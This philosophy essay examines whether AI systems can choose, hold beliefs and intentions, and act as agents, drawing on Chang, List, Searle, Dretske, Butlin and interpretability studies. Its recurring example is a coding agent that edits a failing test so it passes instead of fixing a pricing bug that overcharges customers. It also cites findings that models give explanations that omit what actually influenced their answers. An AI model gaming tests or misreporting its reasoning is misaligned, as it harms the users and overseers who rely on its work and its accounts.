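The idea of creating a reason comes from Ruth Chang's *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*. She imagines someone choosing between a career as a philosopher and one as a trapeze artist. They have looked into both, asked people whose judgement they respect, and become practically certain that their reasons don't settle the matter. Chang says the reasons have "run out". Tossing a coin would be fine for choosing between two dinners, but it seems wrong here, and further thought seems pointless.

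Chang's solution is that deliberation can have two stages. First you weigh the reasons you already have, such as the satisfaction of thinking about deep questions and the thrill of performing stunts. If those don't settle the choice, you can take another consideration, such as your delight in wearing sequins, and make it a reason for you by an act of will. By creating this voluntarist reason, you also help make yourself the kind of person who has most reason to join the circus. This explains why choosing a career differs from choosing dinner, which rarely shapes a person's identity.

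Many philosophers find it bizarre that anyone could create a reason by willing it. If a mafioso could do this, he could give himself a reason to murder his rivals. Chang thinks her version of the view avoids this problem because people can create reasons this way only when their other reasons don't settle what to do, and the mafioso's other reasons presumably weigh against murder.

The AI systems that Swanepoel and Corks examine are mostly ensembles of classifiers. These are groups of neural networks, each trained slightly differently, that vote on a question such as whether a photograph shows a dog or a cat. If the vote is tied, the system may go by which animal was more common in the training pictures, a method Swanepoel and Corks call logic. It may instead average the networks' confidence or copy the label of the most similar known picture. As a last resort, it may follow the network with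 the lowest index number, which gives the same answer every time, or generate a random number, so that the answer can vary.

These are poor examples because there is a fact about whether the photograph shows a dog, and the tie reflects uncertainty about that fact. An act of will would not help resolve that uncertainty. A radiologist who can't tell whether a tumour is malignant shouldn't simply decide that it is benign.

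Swanepoel and Corks's hiring example is closer to Chang's, because it involves deciding what to do rather than what is true. Two candidates are equally good, and a human manager takes one candidate's membership of a debating club as her reason to hire him. Swanepoel and Corks call this "practicing her agency to the fullest extent".

Even this may not be the kind of case Chang has in mind, because she thinks voluntarist reasons have a role only when options are "on a par", which is different from being equal. The usual test for telling the two apart, which Wang (2025) explains in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, is whether a small improvement to one option settles the choice. If two tins of soup are equally good, taking a penny off the price of one should settle it. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. If the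 student learned that he could contribute slightly more to the war than he had thought, he would probably still be torn. So his options weren't equal, although neither was better. Wang calls such options incommensurable.

A system that gives each option a single score can't represent a hard choice, in which neither option is better and the two aren't equal, because one score must be higher or the two must be the same. In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman concludes that there are theoretical limits to what AI can decide. Wang suggests a partial solution. Engineers could give a system several scoring rules that weight its objectives slightly differently, and have it classify a choice as hard whenever the rules disagree about the best option. This resembles an ensemble of classifiers, except that the system uses the disagreement as information about the choice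 instead of only trying to eliminate it. Wang still thinks that such a system couldn't *resolve* a hard choice without the freedom to modify its own objectives.

It isn't clear that people pass the test Swanepoel and Corks set. They observe that most people get out of ties, and suggest that voluntarist reasons might explain how. But people also toss coins, ask a friend, or take whichever tin is nearer, and an observer can't easily tell which of these has happened. Wang points out that someone who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona might have preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by deliberating. And a woman who had settled every tie with a coin would still be acting when she made a cup of tea. Creating reasons may be an impressive thing that some agents do, but failing to do it doesn't show that something isn't an agent.

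Suppose the shop's coding agent finds two equally good repairs. It picks the one with shorter functions and saves a note saying that this project prefers short functions, and later instances of the model follow the note. From the outside this resembles a commitment, since function length had not decided anything before and now decides further choices. But the agent may lack a kind of commitment that Chang (2013) describes in *Commitment, Reasons, and the Will*. A promise gives you a reason because a norm of keeping promises already exists, whereas the commitment you make to someone you love is itself the source of your reason. The note seems more like the promise. Later instances follow it because their training already disposed them to follow such text.

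### Sampling and commitment

A language model doesn't directly produce a word. It computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of one, and the program around it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same request can therefore lead to a repaired program on one run and an altered test on the next. Someone might see this as a sign that the system could have done otherwise. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that it's nothing of the kind. His main argument is about moral responsibility:

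1. Moral responsibility requires commitment-bearing agency, in which an agent can answer for its actions, stand by them or disown them.
2. This requires states that mean something to the agent itself, and the capacity to take its actions as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is what free will amounts to, in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither such states nor this capacity, so they lack free will in that sense.
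5. So language models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Keshet is surely right that randomness isn't choice. If a die roll determined whether the shop's agent altered the test, the agent would have no more control over the outcome. But this only defeats the bad argument that a system chooses because its output is partly random. Engineers can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, and the question of whether the system chooses would remain. Randomness may also affect less than it seems to. If the agent altered the test in all of a hundred runs, chance would have determined the wording of the edit but not whether the agent made it.

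He says much the same about reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps and may compare several candidate answers. In his view, they select an answer because it is likely, consistent or high-scoring, without recognising anything as a reason. His account of training is incomplete. He says developers train these models to predict the next token and don't use sampling in training. That describes the first stage, but many current models also go through reinforcement learning, in which the model samples its own outputs and training reinforces those that score well. This doesn't show that the models have commitments, but it means one can't infer their absence from next-token prediction alone.

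Keshet replies to two likely objections. Compatibilists hold that free will is compatible with determinism, the view that earlier events fix everything that happens. Many of them require only that an action come from a mechanism that responds to reasons. Keshet accepts this for the sake of argument, but says that statistical correlations govern a language model's behaviour and that it doesn't evaluate reasons or endorse its outputs. But being governed by statistical correlations doesn't rule out responding to reasons. If the user mentions that the postage charge has gone up, the agent may update the test, and if she says that it hasn't, the agent may repair the program. Its behaviour would then respond to a relevant consideration. Keshet would say that the agent still doesn't recognise the consideration *as* a reason, which may be true but needs a separate argument.

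Functionalists hold that a state is mental because of the causal role it plays, and therefore that a computer with the right organisation would have mental states. Keshet answers that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. Functionalists can agree, because they also care about what happens between input and output. Keshet adds that no functional organisation is enough without intrinsic significance and authorship, but this is exactly what functionalists deny.

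Even if Keshet's argument succeeds, its conclusion is about responsibility, and a cat can act without being responsible for what it does. So when he says that his opponents haven't established "genuine agency", he needs to mean the kind of agency that involves responsibility for the argument to support his claim.

### List's case for free will in AI

List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, starts from the example of a judge who wants to know whether a defendant planned his crime or was sleepwalking. The judge doesn't ask whether he could have broken the laws of nature or whether he controlled everything that formed his character. List concludes that free will has three parts. The first is intentional agency, which means pursuing goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. The second is alternative possibilities, which means that more than one course of action is sometimes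 open to the agent. The third is causal control, which means that the agent's beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does.

List tests whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether we can explain its behaviour adequately without treating it as something that chooses. Political scientists explain votes by citing what voters want and which parties they could vote for, and listing the states of voters' neurons would not explain the votes. If we need explanations of this kind for an AI system, List thinks it has free will in a practical sense. He doesn't claim that any particular system passes this test.

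Determinism seems to rule out alternative possibilities, since the exact state of a deterministic computer allows only one next step. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. For example, the description "the coding agent has seen the failing test and has not settled on a repair" fits countless exact states of the machine, perhaps differing in a line of some file or the starting value of a random number generator. Some of these lead to a repaired program and others to an altered test, so the described state has at least two possible futures even though each exact state has only one. List thinks that choice belongs to this higher level of description and that the lower level is irrelevant to it.

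He also explains causal control at the higher level. Suppose you raise your arm to vote in a committee. Your intention made the difference if you would not have raised your arm without it, and would still have raised your arm with it in slightly different circumstances. The exact state of your brain is too detailed to have made the difference, because you would still have voted if a few neurons had fired differently.

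List's account of free will is meant to exclude thermostats and even chess computers. A chess program can be described as choosing, since it considers the legal moves and plays the one with the highest score. List thinks it can be explained equally well as a device that goes from each position to exactly one next position. He also rejects the objection that AI systems lack free will because they only respond to prompts. They may have it while they are working, and their agency may be on hold between prompts, like a hibernating animal's.

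### What the distinction between levels answers

List has a good answer to Swanepoel if "programming" means code. The code fixes each step of the coding agent's work, but the agent still has the options of repairing the program, altering the test or asking the user, because those options belong to a different level of description. His answer doesn't show that any breach was deliberate. A roulette wheel also has many possible outcomes when we describe it coarsely, and it doesn't choose among them. So the requirement of alternative possibilities is easy to meet on List's account, and whether a system chooses depends mostly on whether it is an intentional agent.

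The distinction is less useful against the argument about ties. It does show that a random number needn't fully explain what a system does, since noise in someone's brain might also play a part when she commits herself to the circus. But the system would still have to make a commitment at the higher level, and a classifier that picks the option with the lowest index number makes none. List's better reply is that he doesn't require such a commitment, because a system could meet all three of his conditions without ever creating a reason.

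Given the distinction, Keshet can't infer from how a model produces tokens that it doesn't choose, since a description of neurons also leaves out a person's reasons. The distinction doesn't answer his claim that nothing in a language model amounts to owning an action, but List may not need to dispute that claim. List separates free will from moral responsibility, which he thinks also requires a capacity for moral thought. He and Keshet could agree that the coding agent isn't to blame for the overcharging. They disagree about whether being indispensable to an explanation makes beliefs and desires real enough for choice. Keshet thinks describing a model in terms of beliefs and desires is useful only for prediction.

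List's treatment of the chess computer also raises a problem for his test. If a system fails whenever someone could *in principle* describe it as going from one state to the next, then the coding agent fails too, because its model is a very large mathematical function. So he must mean that a system fails only if such a description is usable in practice. But then a system could lose its free will because researchers had found a simpler explanation of how it works, even though the system hadn't changed.

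His criterion for causal control is easier to apply to a program than to a person, because one can rerun a program with a single thing changed. The user could ask the shop's agent to find out why the total is £14, without mentioning the test, and see whether it still alters the test. She could also keep the original request and rename the files. Suppose the agent alters the test only when someone has asked it to make the test pass, whatever the files are called. Then something connected with that aim is making the difference. It might be an aim that the system has, or only the user's sentence, triggering the behaviour much as a coin triggers a vending machine. Changing the request can't distinguish between these explanations. To do that, someone would have to find a state inside the model that functions as an aim, and change it while keeping the user's words the same.

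## Do AI systems have beliefs, desires and intentions of their own?

Suppose a researcher finds a state inside the coding agent's model that functions as an aim, and changing it stops the agent from altering the test. This shows that the state affects what the agent does, but not yet that the agent wants anything. To want a test to pass, a system must have a state that is about the test. John Searle argued that a computer's states, like words on a page, are about things only because people use and interpret them that way.

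### Searle's argument

The words "Total: £14" on a receipt are about a sum of money because people use such marks to record prices. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. The customer's belief that she paid £14 has original intentionality, because it is about that sum without anyone having to interpret it.

Searle's best-known argument that computers lack original intentionality is a thought experiment from 1980. He imagines himself in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in slips of paper with Chinese characters, and the rulebook, which identifies characters only by their shapes, tells him which ones to pass back. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle says a computer running a program does nothing more than he does in the room. He concludes that running a program isn't enough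 for understanding, and that whatever meaning the computer's symbols have comes from the people who write the program and read its output.

If Searle is right, the coding agent produces a sentence about the failing test, and the user supplies its meaning. The agent would have no belief that the total is £14 and no desire to make the test pass, so under the standard conception it would not be acting.

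Many critics reply that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and still not understand Chinese. Others suggest connecting the room to cameras and mechanical arms, so that its symbols relate to the world. Searle thought a camera would only supply more symbols. But a brain receives only electrical signals from the eyes, and Searle accepted that brains understand things. He attributed this to their causal powers and left it to science to discover which ones matter. So even if his argument shows that following rules isn't enough for understanding, it doesn't show that a computer must lack whatever else is needed.

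The idea that meaning comes from programmers also fits older designs with components called beliefs and desires better than it fits trained networks. In the older designs, a programmer decides what each variable stands for, but nobody does this for the numbers inside a trained network, and researchers have to run experiments to find out whether those numbers stand for anything.

### Meaning from function and learning

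Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan both tried to explain original intentionality in terms of function. A heart has the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping it, and it would have that function even if nobody thought about hearts. If an internal state can have the function of indicating something in the same way, it can be about that thing without an interpreter, and it can be wrong, just as a heart can fail to pump.

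*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) explains Dretske's version with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system goes into a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird learns to peck when its visual system is in that state, partly because the state correlates with red pellets. From then on the state has the function of indicating red pellets, and Dretske is willing to say that the bird thinks there is one in front of it. If it pecks at a red bead, it has made a mistake.

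Dretske required learning in order to exclude simpler cases. A thermostat responds to cold, but only because a designer built it to. The scarlet gilia, a plant, changes the colour of its flowers in midsummer, but it never learned to. Daniel Dennett objected that it's unclear why learning should produce thought when evolution and design can't.

Trained networks seem to meet Dretske's conditions. Butlin discusses AlexNet, a network from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training it assigns a probability to each category, receives the correct label, and has its connections adjusted to make that label more likely next time. Some pattern of activity comes to correlate with pictures of pandas, and training preserves the link from that pattern to the label "panda" because of this correlation. On Dretske's account, then, AlexNet has something like the thought that there is a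 panda, and labelling the picture is an action. Dretske, however, wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible because nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had discussed networks that learn.

Butlin concludes that Dretske's conditions for agency are too easy to meet, because AlexNet meets them without pursuing any goal. This seems right, but Dretske could still be right about meaning. The network's panda state might be about pandas without any help from us, even though the network does nothing on purpose.

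Language models are a harder case because the first stage of their training rewards them only for predicting text. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, reports an argument by Stoljar and Zhang against attributing beliefs to them. Suppose ChatGPT says that the best bananas grow in the tropics. They argue that if it believes this, its evidence must be a belief about how people use the word "banana", and nothing about the use of a word entails anything about fruit. But they confuse what caused a belief with the evidence for it. Patterns of light on my retina caused my belief that there is a banana on the table, and I have no beliefs about those patterns.

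Even so, a state that helps predict text might have only the function of tracking text. Coelho Mollo and Millière think later training can change this, because reinforcement learning that rewards true answers gives the model's states the function of representing the world accurately. Semler replies that the function comes from the data developers actually use, which may not match what they intended or what is true. I think this reply bears more on what a state is about than on whether it is about anything. For example, if developers had trained the shop's agent by rewarding it when tests passed, it might have a state whose function was to track whether tests pass, but none whose function was to track whether customers pay the right price.

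### Words without beliefs

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) argues that a language model's words might have meaning even if the model has no mental states. Sceptics think a language model no more uses language than an ant that happens to trace a sentence in the sand. Grindrod finds it implausible that these models are sources of mental intentionality. But he points out that language differs from thought because speakers rely on an existing system of words. For example, most people who use the name "Aristotle" have done nothing to give it its meaning.

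Grindrod draws on Millikan, who thinks that words and sentence forms have functions. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), she holds that a form has truth conditions when it does its job by means of a mapping between the form and some state of the world. Grindrod applies this theory to language models, arguing that a model uses such a mapping when it produces words. Its sentences would then be meaningful without depending on a reader to make them so.

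Freire and colleagues object that even if Millikan's theory is true and applies to language models, it doesn't establish whether a model performs the mapping intentionally, so it can't justify attributing mental properties to the model. They are right, but Grindrod can agree, since he never claimed that the models have such properties. The objection is better aimed at anyone who uses his conclusion to argue that AI systems act. The shop's agent might write a meaningful and true sentence, "The total is £14", without believing it, and on the standard conception it takes a belief and a desire to produce an action.

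### Two ways of learning what to do

Butlin thinks that reinforcement learning systems, unlike AlexNet, can behave as they do because of what their behaviour leads to. AlexNet's label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, a system's outputs affect its later inputs, and it has to learn which outputs put it in a good position.

Suppose a program controls a mouse in a computer game. From the start, the mouse can go right and get seeds worth 4 points, or go left into a room with a lever. Going left earns nothing, but pressing the lever produces cheese worth 10 points. A common method called Q-learning keeps an estimate, Q, of how good each action is in each situation. After every move the program calculates an error:

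R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the program has just received, and Q(s, a) is its old estimate for the action it took. Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a discount for later rewards, say 0.9. The program then adjusts its old estimate to correct part of the error, say half.

If every estimate starts at zero, the first press of the lever gives an error of 10, so the estimate for pressing rises to 5. On the next trip, going left still earns nothing, but it leads to the lever, where the estimate for pressing is now 5. The error is 0.9 × 5, or 4.5, so the estimate for going left rises to 2.25. With more trips it approaches 9, well above the 4 points for seeds. The mouse now goes left because of what going left makes possible. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour, and he thinks it makes the program an agent in a minimal sense.

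This program is "model-free", meaning that it stores a number for each action but no record of where the actions lead. A "model-based" program stores a map (left leads to the lever, and the lever produces cheese) and, separately, the value of each outcome. It chooses an action by using the map to look ahead.

The two programs behave differently if the cheese becomes worthless and they receive this information before the next trip. The model-based program changes the value of cheese from 10 to 0, uses its map, and goes right. The model-free program can't use the information, because its estimate for going left contains nothing about cheese. With the numbers above, it goes left four more times before the estimate falls below 4. Psychologists run similar experiments on animals by making a food unattractive and seeing whether the animal still works for it.

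In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that we can reasonably say model-based systems are able to act for reasons. If the goal is to get cheese, the fact that the lever produces cheese is a reason to go left. A model-based system represents that fact and goes left because of it. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) gives this capacity an even larger role, arguing that the essential property of agency in general is modelling the possible outcomes of one's actions.

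A version of the cheese test for the shop's coding agent would have the user mention that she will delete the failing test tomorrow. If the agent then works on the price calculation instead of editing the test, it is behaving like the model-based mouse. It could do so even if its developers trained it with a model-free method, because a language model can write out the likely results of an edit before making it.

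### Dung's stronger requirement

Dung objects that Butlin has shown only that these systems have goal-directed control, meaning that they choose actions by combining the value of outcomes with information about how to reach them. He accepts that this is part of agency but thinks acting for a reason takes more. A person's brain also calculates the likely results of different movements, but she can't reflect on these calculations or experience them. If using such calculations were enough for intentional action, each small adjustment of her fingers as she reached for a cup might count as an intentional action in its own right. Dung therefore requires mental states that belong to the person, or to the system as a whole.

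His own proposal has two requirements. First, the system must have beliefs, for which he borrows an account by Newen and Starzak. On their account, beliefs carry information separately from any particular motive, so the system can combine them with one another and with different motives. Beliefs also have some internal structure, with parts that stand for things and their properties, and they change in response to new evidence. Second, the system must be able to represent its reasons *as* reasons, reflect on them, and endorse or reject them.

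The model-based mouse has a little of what belief requires. Its map is separate from its values, so a mouse that wanted seeds could use the same map. But the mouse can't consider whether the points are worth having, or whether the cheese is a good reason to act.

Dung says that beliefs and reflection are jointly sufficient for intentional agency, and leaves open whether they are necessary. This matters for his objection to Butlin, because if a system can own its reasons in other ways, the mouse program's lack of reflection doesn't show that it fails to act for reasons of its own. Reflection also looks too demanding as a general requirement. A dog that finds the front door shut and runs round to the back seems to do so for a reason, though it surely doesn't examine that reason. Dung's point about the brain's hidden calculations is more persuasive, but it supports a requirement of ownership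 rather than reflection. We can explain what the finger calculations lack without mentioning reflection, since they are available only for steering the hand. If the woman believes that the cup is hot, by contrast, she can use that belief to pick it up by the handle, warn a friend, or wait before drinking.

### Evidence from inside language models

Researchers can look for states like this by examining and altering a model's internal activity while it works. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt so far. The researchers gave two models questions containing a false suggestion that contradicted what the models knew. A prompt might cite an encyclopedia as saying that the capital of France is New York, and then ask for the capital of France. The model reasoned in writing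 before answering. The researchers treated the competing representations of Paris and New York as beliefs and the final answer as an action.

To measure the strength of a "belief", the researchers copied the model's internal state at some point in its reasoning into a separate run of the same model. The copied state took the place of the last word in the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then mentioned Paris, they counted Paris as present in the copied state. They repeated this at many points, then subtracted the score for the false answer from the score for the true one. A positive result means the true answer dominated. The table gives the median for 300 factual questions in each condition.

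| What the prompt added to the question | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| The false answer, stated as fact | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The false answer, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false answer, from a reliable source | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| An instruction to trust its own knowledge over the user's | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| An instruction to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

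So the internal balance shifted with the credibility of the source, as a belief should, and it predicted which answer the model gave. To test whether it also helped to *cause* the answer, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues took an internal state that encoded the answer the model had not chosen and added it repeatedly during the reasoning. They report that this moved the model's relative preference for the two answers in the intended direction between 66.7% and 85.4% of the time across the two models and two kinds of task, where chance would be 50%. The final answer did not necessarily change that often.

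They also tested whether the models could monitor these states. They gave each model 30 examples labelled low, middle or high according to the strength of one of its "beliefs", without explaining the labels, and then had it label new cases. Guessing would get 33% right. On factual questions, Gemma scored 42% to 48% and Llama 46% to 54%. On the other task, working out what a pronoun in an ambiguous sentence referred to, Gemma scored 39% to 43% and Llama was barely above chance. When the researchers strengthened the false answer to a factual question inside Gemma without changing the question's text, Gemma labelled that answer "high" in 47% of cases, up from 17%. This is good evidence that the labels depended partly on the model's internal state and not just on the wording.

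The study has important limits. A state from which one can recover the word "Paris" need not be a belief that Paris is the capital of France, since someone can have Paris in mind while denying that it is a capital. Averaging over the whole reasoning process reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The models can label their states, but this doesn't show that they use this ability to revise them. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues say it remains unclear how monitoring might update a belief. They also assumed from the start that language models are agents, so their results can't independently support that claim.

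Some of the best evidence of something like an intention in an AI system comes from a study of how a model writes rhymes. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found that a representation of "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line. When they suppressed it, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green" instead, it wrote a line leading up to that word.

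This resembles what Bratman says plans do, because the model chose the ending first and that choice shaped the steps towards it. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a model trained to predict the next word never looks beyond that word. But the plan covered only one line of a couplet, and finding it does not show that a model can have an aim that guides days of programming. The researchers also said that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

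### From a cause to a belief

If altering a state changes the system's output, the state is a cause of that output, but many causes of behaviour, such as a garbled file name, aren't beliefs. I would judge whether a state is a belief that belongs to the system by how widely the system uses it and whether it changes in response to evidence.

Suppose the shop's agent has an internal state that corresponds to the postage charge having gone up. If this state is a belief, it should lead the agent to update the test when repairing the tests and to quote £14 when answering a customer. It should weaken if the user shows the agent a price list with the old charge. Researchers could induce the state artificially and see whether these behaviours change together. If only the edit to the test changes, and evidence has no effect, the state is more like a reflex.

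The evidence on this question is mixed. Freire and colleagues warn that a model may not use the information that researchers can find in its internal states. But they also describe an experiment in which a network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello developed a representation of the board, and altering that representation affected its moves. Semler cites other work that found language models' internal representations of a situation to be fragile. Some models that learned a fact in the form "A is B" could not work out that B is A. She also criticises researchers for generalising from very few cases. One study that claimed a model understood words for artefacts much as people do tested only mops, pencils and whistles. She concludes that existing AI systems don't have mental states and that the burden of proof is on those who think they do.

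Semler is right to ask for more than a handful of examples, but uneven performance doesn't prove that a system lacks beliefs. A commuter may know her way to work but be unable to give directions for the reverse route, and she still has beliefs about where things are. Most of the failures Semler lists also come from models from 2024 or earlier. The later experiments support the more modest claim that language models have states with some of the features of belief, at least within a single task.

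These studies show much less about desire. In the mouse program, the value of cheese works somewhat like a desire, because it combines with different maps to produce different behaviour. A system doesn't necessarily want the reward used to train it, since the reward may only have shaped its habits. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues looked for competing answers, but not for a motive that would make a model prefer true answers to false ones. Finding beliefs alone would not show that a system acts, because on Davidson's theory a reason for acting includes a desire.

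### Knowing what one is doing

Anscombe instead held that an agent who acts intentionally has practical knowledge, which is knowledge of what she is doing that doesn't depend on observation. Zhang and Varshney's *Conceptualizing Agency* adopts Schwenkler's summary of this idea, that a person does something intentionally only if she knows she is doing it and can explain why, both without observing her action. Someone sketching a robot, for example, doesn't watch his hand to find out what he is drawing.

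If the user asks the shop's agent why it changed the test, it may answer "To make the test pass". If a new instance of the model has inferred this purpose from the record of the work, it knows the purpose only as another programmer might. The instance that made the edit can also read the record, so a correct answer afterwards is weak evidence of practical knowledge.

Models' explanations of their own answers are also sometimes wrong. Semler mentions experiments in which something in the prompt biased a model's answer, but the model's step-by-step explanation left it out. Lindsey and colleagues found something similar when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One process inside the model estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

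These mistakes don't settle the matter, because people make them too. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers choosing among identical pairs of stockings tended to take the pair on the right, but said they had chosen it for its quality. The shoppers still knew that they were choosing stockings. Anscombe's requirement concerns what someone is doing and what for, and a person can know that without knowing what goes on in her brain. A model that misdescribes its arithmetic might similarly know that it is adding two numbers. Leaving out what actually influenced an answer is a more serious failure, though people commonly do this too.

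The labelling experiment doesn't show that models have practical knowledge either. Gemma had some access to its own states, but it learned to detect them from labelled examples, much as a patient might learn to recognise the signs of low blood sugar. Anscombe would probably have counted this as a kind of inward observation.

One of her own examples suggests a better test. A man goes round a shop with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man picks up margarine when butter is on his list, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record. The coding agent might write "I am correcting the postage calculation" and then edit the test instead. If it notices the mismatch and repairs the calculation, its sentence is working like the shopping list, but if it only changes the sentence to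 fit the edit, the sentence is working like the detective's record. Agents that keep a written plan and correct their work to fit it do at least some of what the man does with his list.

Zhang and Varshney would not accept this. They say that an AI system's explanations can only simulate giving reasons, because people learn to give reasons by sharing a world of meaning with other conscious beings. They are mainly concerned that the human user may lose practical knowledge of his own drawing when he can say only that the AI shaded it that way. They offer little argument about the AI system itself beyond its lack of consciousness. Not everyone accepts Anscombe's requirement, either. Davidson described a man who presses hard as he writes, trying to make ten carbon copies. The man doesn't know whether he is succeeding, but if he is, he is making ten copies on purpose.

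### Whether agency needs consciousness

Swanepoel suggests that AI systems may fail her conditions for lack of phenomenal consciousness, because she thinks that identifying with one's desires and having a sense of oneself, of time and of one's surroundings involve feeling something. Her example is learning to ride a bicycle. The rider learns how it feels to topple and to be upright, rather than calculating the angle at which the bicycle will fall.

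The example shows that people use feelings to control what they do, but a robot could keep a bicycle upright with sensors and a motor. Swanepoel says only that there is a relationship between consciousness and her conditions, "one of correlation perhaps". We can't infer from a correlation in human beings what a different kind of agent would need.

A deeper argument is that nothing could be *about* anything without experience. Some philosophers defend this because they think facts about causes and functions don't settle what a state is about. A frog snaps at flies, but also at any other small dark thing that moves, so its visual state might be about flies, food, or moving specks, and its evolutionary history seems to fit all of these. Conscious thought doesn't seem to leave this open, since I know that I am thinking about a fly. Searle later took a related view, that an unconscious state is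 mental only if it could in principle become conscious. If this is right, Dretske's learned functions can't give a network beliefs, and Keshet is right that nothing in a language model means anything to it. But it isn't obvious how experience would settle what a thought is about. A fly and a convincing model of one can look exactly the same, so how things seem to me doesn't by itself determine which one I am thinking about.

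To argue that agency doesn't need consciousness, Semler looks at each of the mental states that action requires. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country, and she relies on this when she packs her passport for Zurich, but believing it doesn't feel like anything. Thea wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, and this desire needn't involve any feeling either. Someone can intend to raise her arm without noticing the intention. Semler concludes that we can imagine a being that has mental states like these and no conscious ones.

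That last step is doubtful. Some banknotes are forgeries, but it doesn't follow that all banknotes could have been, since there would then have been nothing to forge. Perhaps Kaitlyn's belief about Switzerland counts as a belief only because she could consciously call it to mind, or because it is connected to other beliefs she has consciously considered. Semler's better argument is that the main theories of belief don't mention experience, but define belief by what it represents, its causal role, or the pattern of behaviour it helps us interpret. She admits that some theories of desire tie it to pleasure, but replies that pleasure often results from getting what one wants, so it can't be the same as wanting it. Anyone who thinks consciousness is necessary has to explain what these theories leave out.

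Dung defines agency without mentioning consciousness, for mostly practical reasons. Consciousness is hard to investigate, and if agency depended on it, finding out which systems are agents would be just as hard. He also wants the concept of agency to explain differences between systems that the concept of consciousness doesn't. These are good reasons for researchers to study the two separately, but they aren't evidence that one can exist without the other. Dung himself calls it an open question whether intentional action requires consciousness.

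If aboutness depends on experience, then showing that Gemma's representation of Paris responds to evidence and guides its answers is not enough to show that Gemma believes anything. Someone would first have to show that Gemma is conscious. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues reason in the other direction, treating belief-guided agency as a possible sign of consciousness. They took their test from a list of such signs, and they say that passing it doesn't prove that a model is conscious.

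## Must an agent set its own goals or be alive?

One might object that even if an AI system has desires, they aren't its own because people put them there. The shop's coding agent works on the failing test because the user asked it to, and it does what users ask because its developers trained it to. On this view, it has operational autonomy but no goal autonomy, and something that only serves other people's goals is not an agent, or is one only in a thin sense. Other philosophers think AI systems lack something like life. A bacterium must keep itself going or die, and they hold that this need gives it goals of its own.

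### Borrowed goals

Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, gives the example of software that monitors a patient's mental health. It learns to recognise warning signs that nobody listed in advance, and may then suggest a helpline. When the evidence is unclear, it may overestimate the risk of self-harm. Popa says that the software's workings don't fully explain this caution, which also reflects the designers' wish for patients to seek help. So the software pursues a goal that belongs to the people who designed and approved it.

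She accepts that AI systems can set goals, but only sub-goals that serve the goals built into their design. She would say the same of artificial organisms that could reproduce. If scientists gave them that ability because it was cheaper than building each generation from scratch, the research project would explain why the offspring exist. She thinks animals are different because survival and reproduction count as an animal's own goals, even if it can't represent them.

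Popa grants AI systems a minimal kind of agency but denies them moral agency. Her main concern is to keep responsibility with people. If a Mars rover learns its own way of driving and falls into a hole, she thinks its designers should be held responsible for the fall, which defeats the purpose they built it for.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, are stricter. They distinguish three kinds of agency:

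- **Basic agency** is acting towards goals in a way that responds to one's surroundings, as a bacterium does when it adjusts its movements to stay alive.
- **Autonomous agency** also requires setting one's own goals, having a decent range of options, and being able to examine and revise one's values. A man stuck in a pit who can only drink his last drop of water now or later has a choice, but he isn't directing his own life.
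- **Moral agency** is the answerability that a bear lacks when it steals food from campers.

They argue that current AI systems have neither basic nor autonomous agency, though they allow that future systems might have a limited moral agency without being conscious.

They deny that AI systems have basic agency partly because these systems pursue objectives that people specified in advance. But a bacterium, their own example of a basic agent, didn't choose survival as its aim and can't replace that aim with another. If a fixed objective rules out basic agency, then the bacterium isn't a basic agent either. They could reply that a bacterium is flexible about how it reaches its aim, but so is a coding agent that tries another repair when the first one fails.

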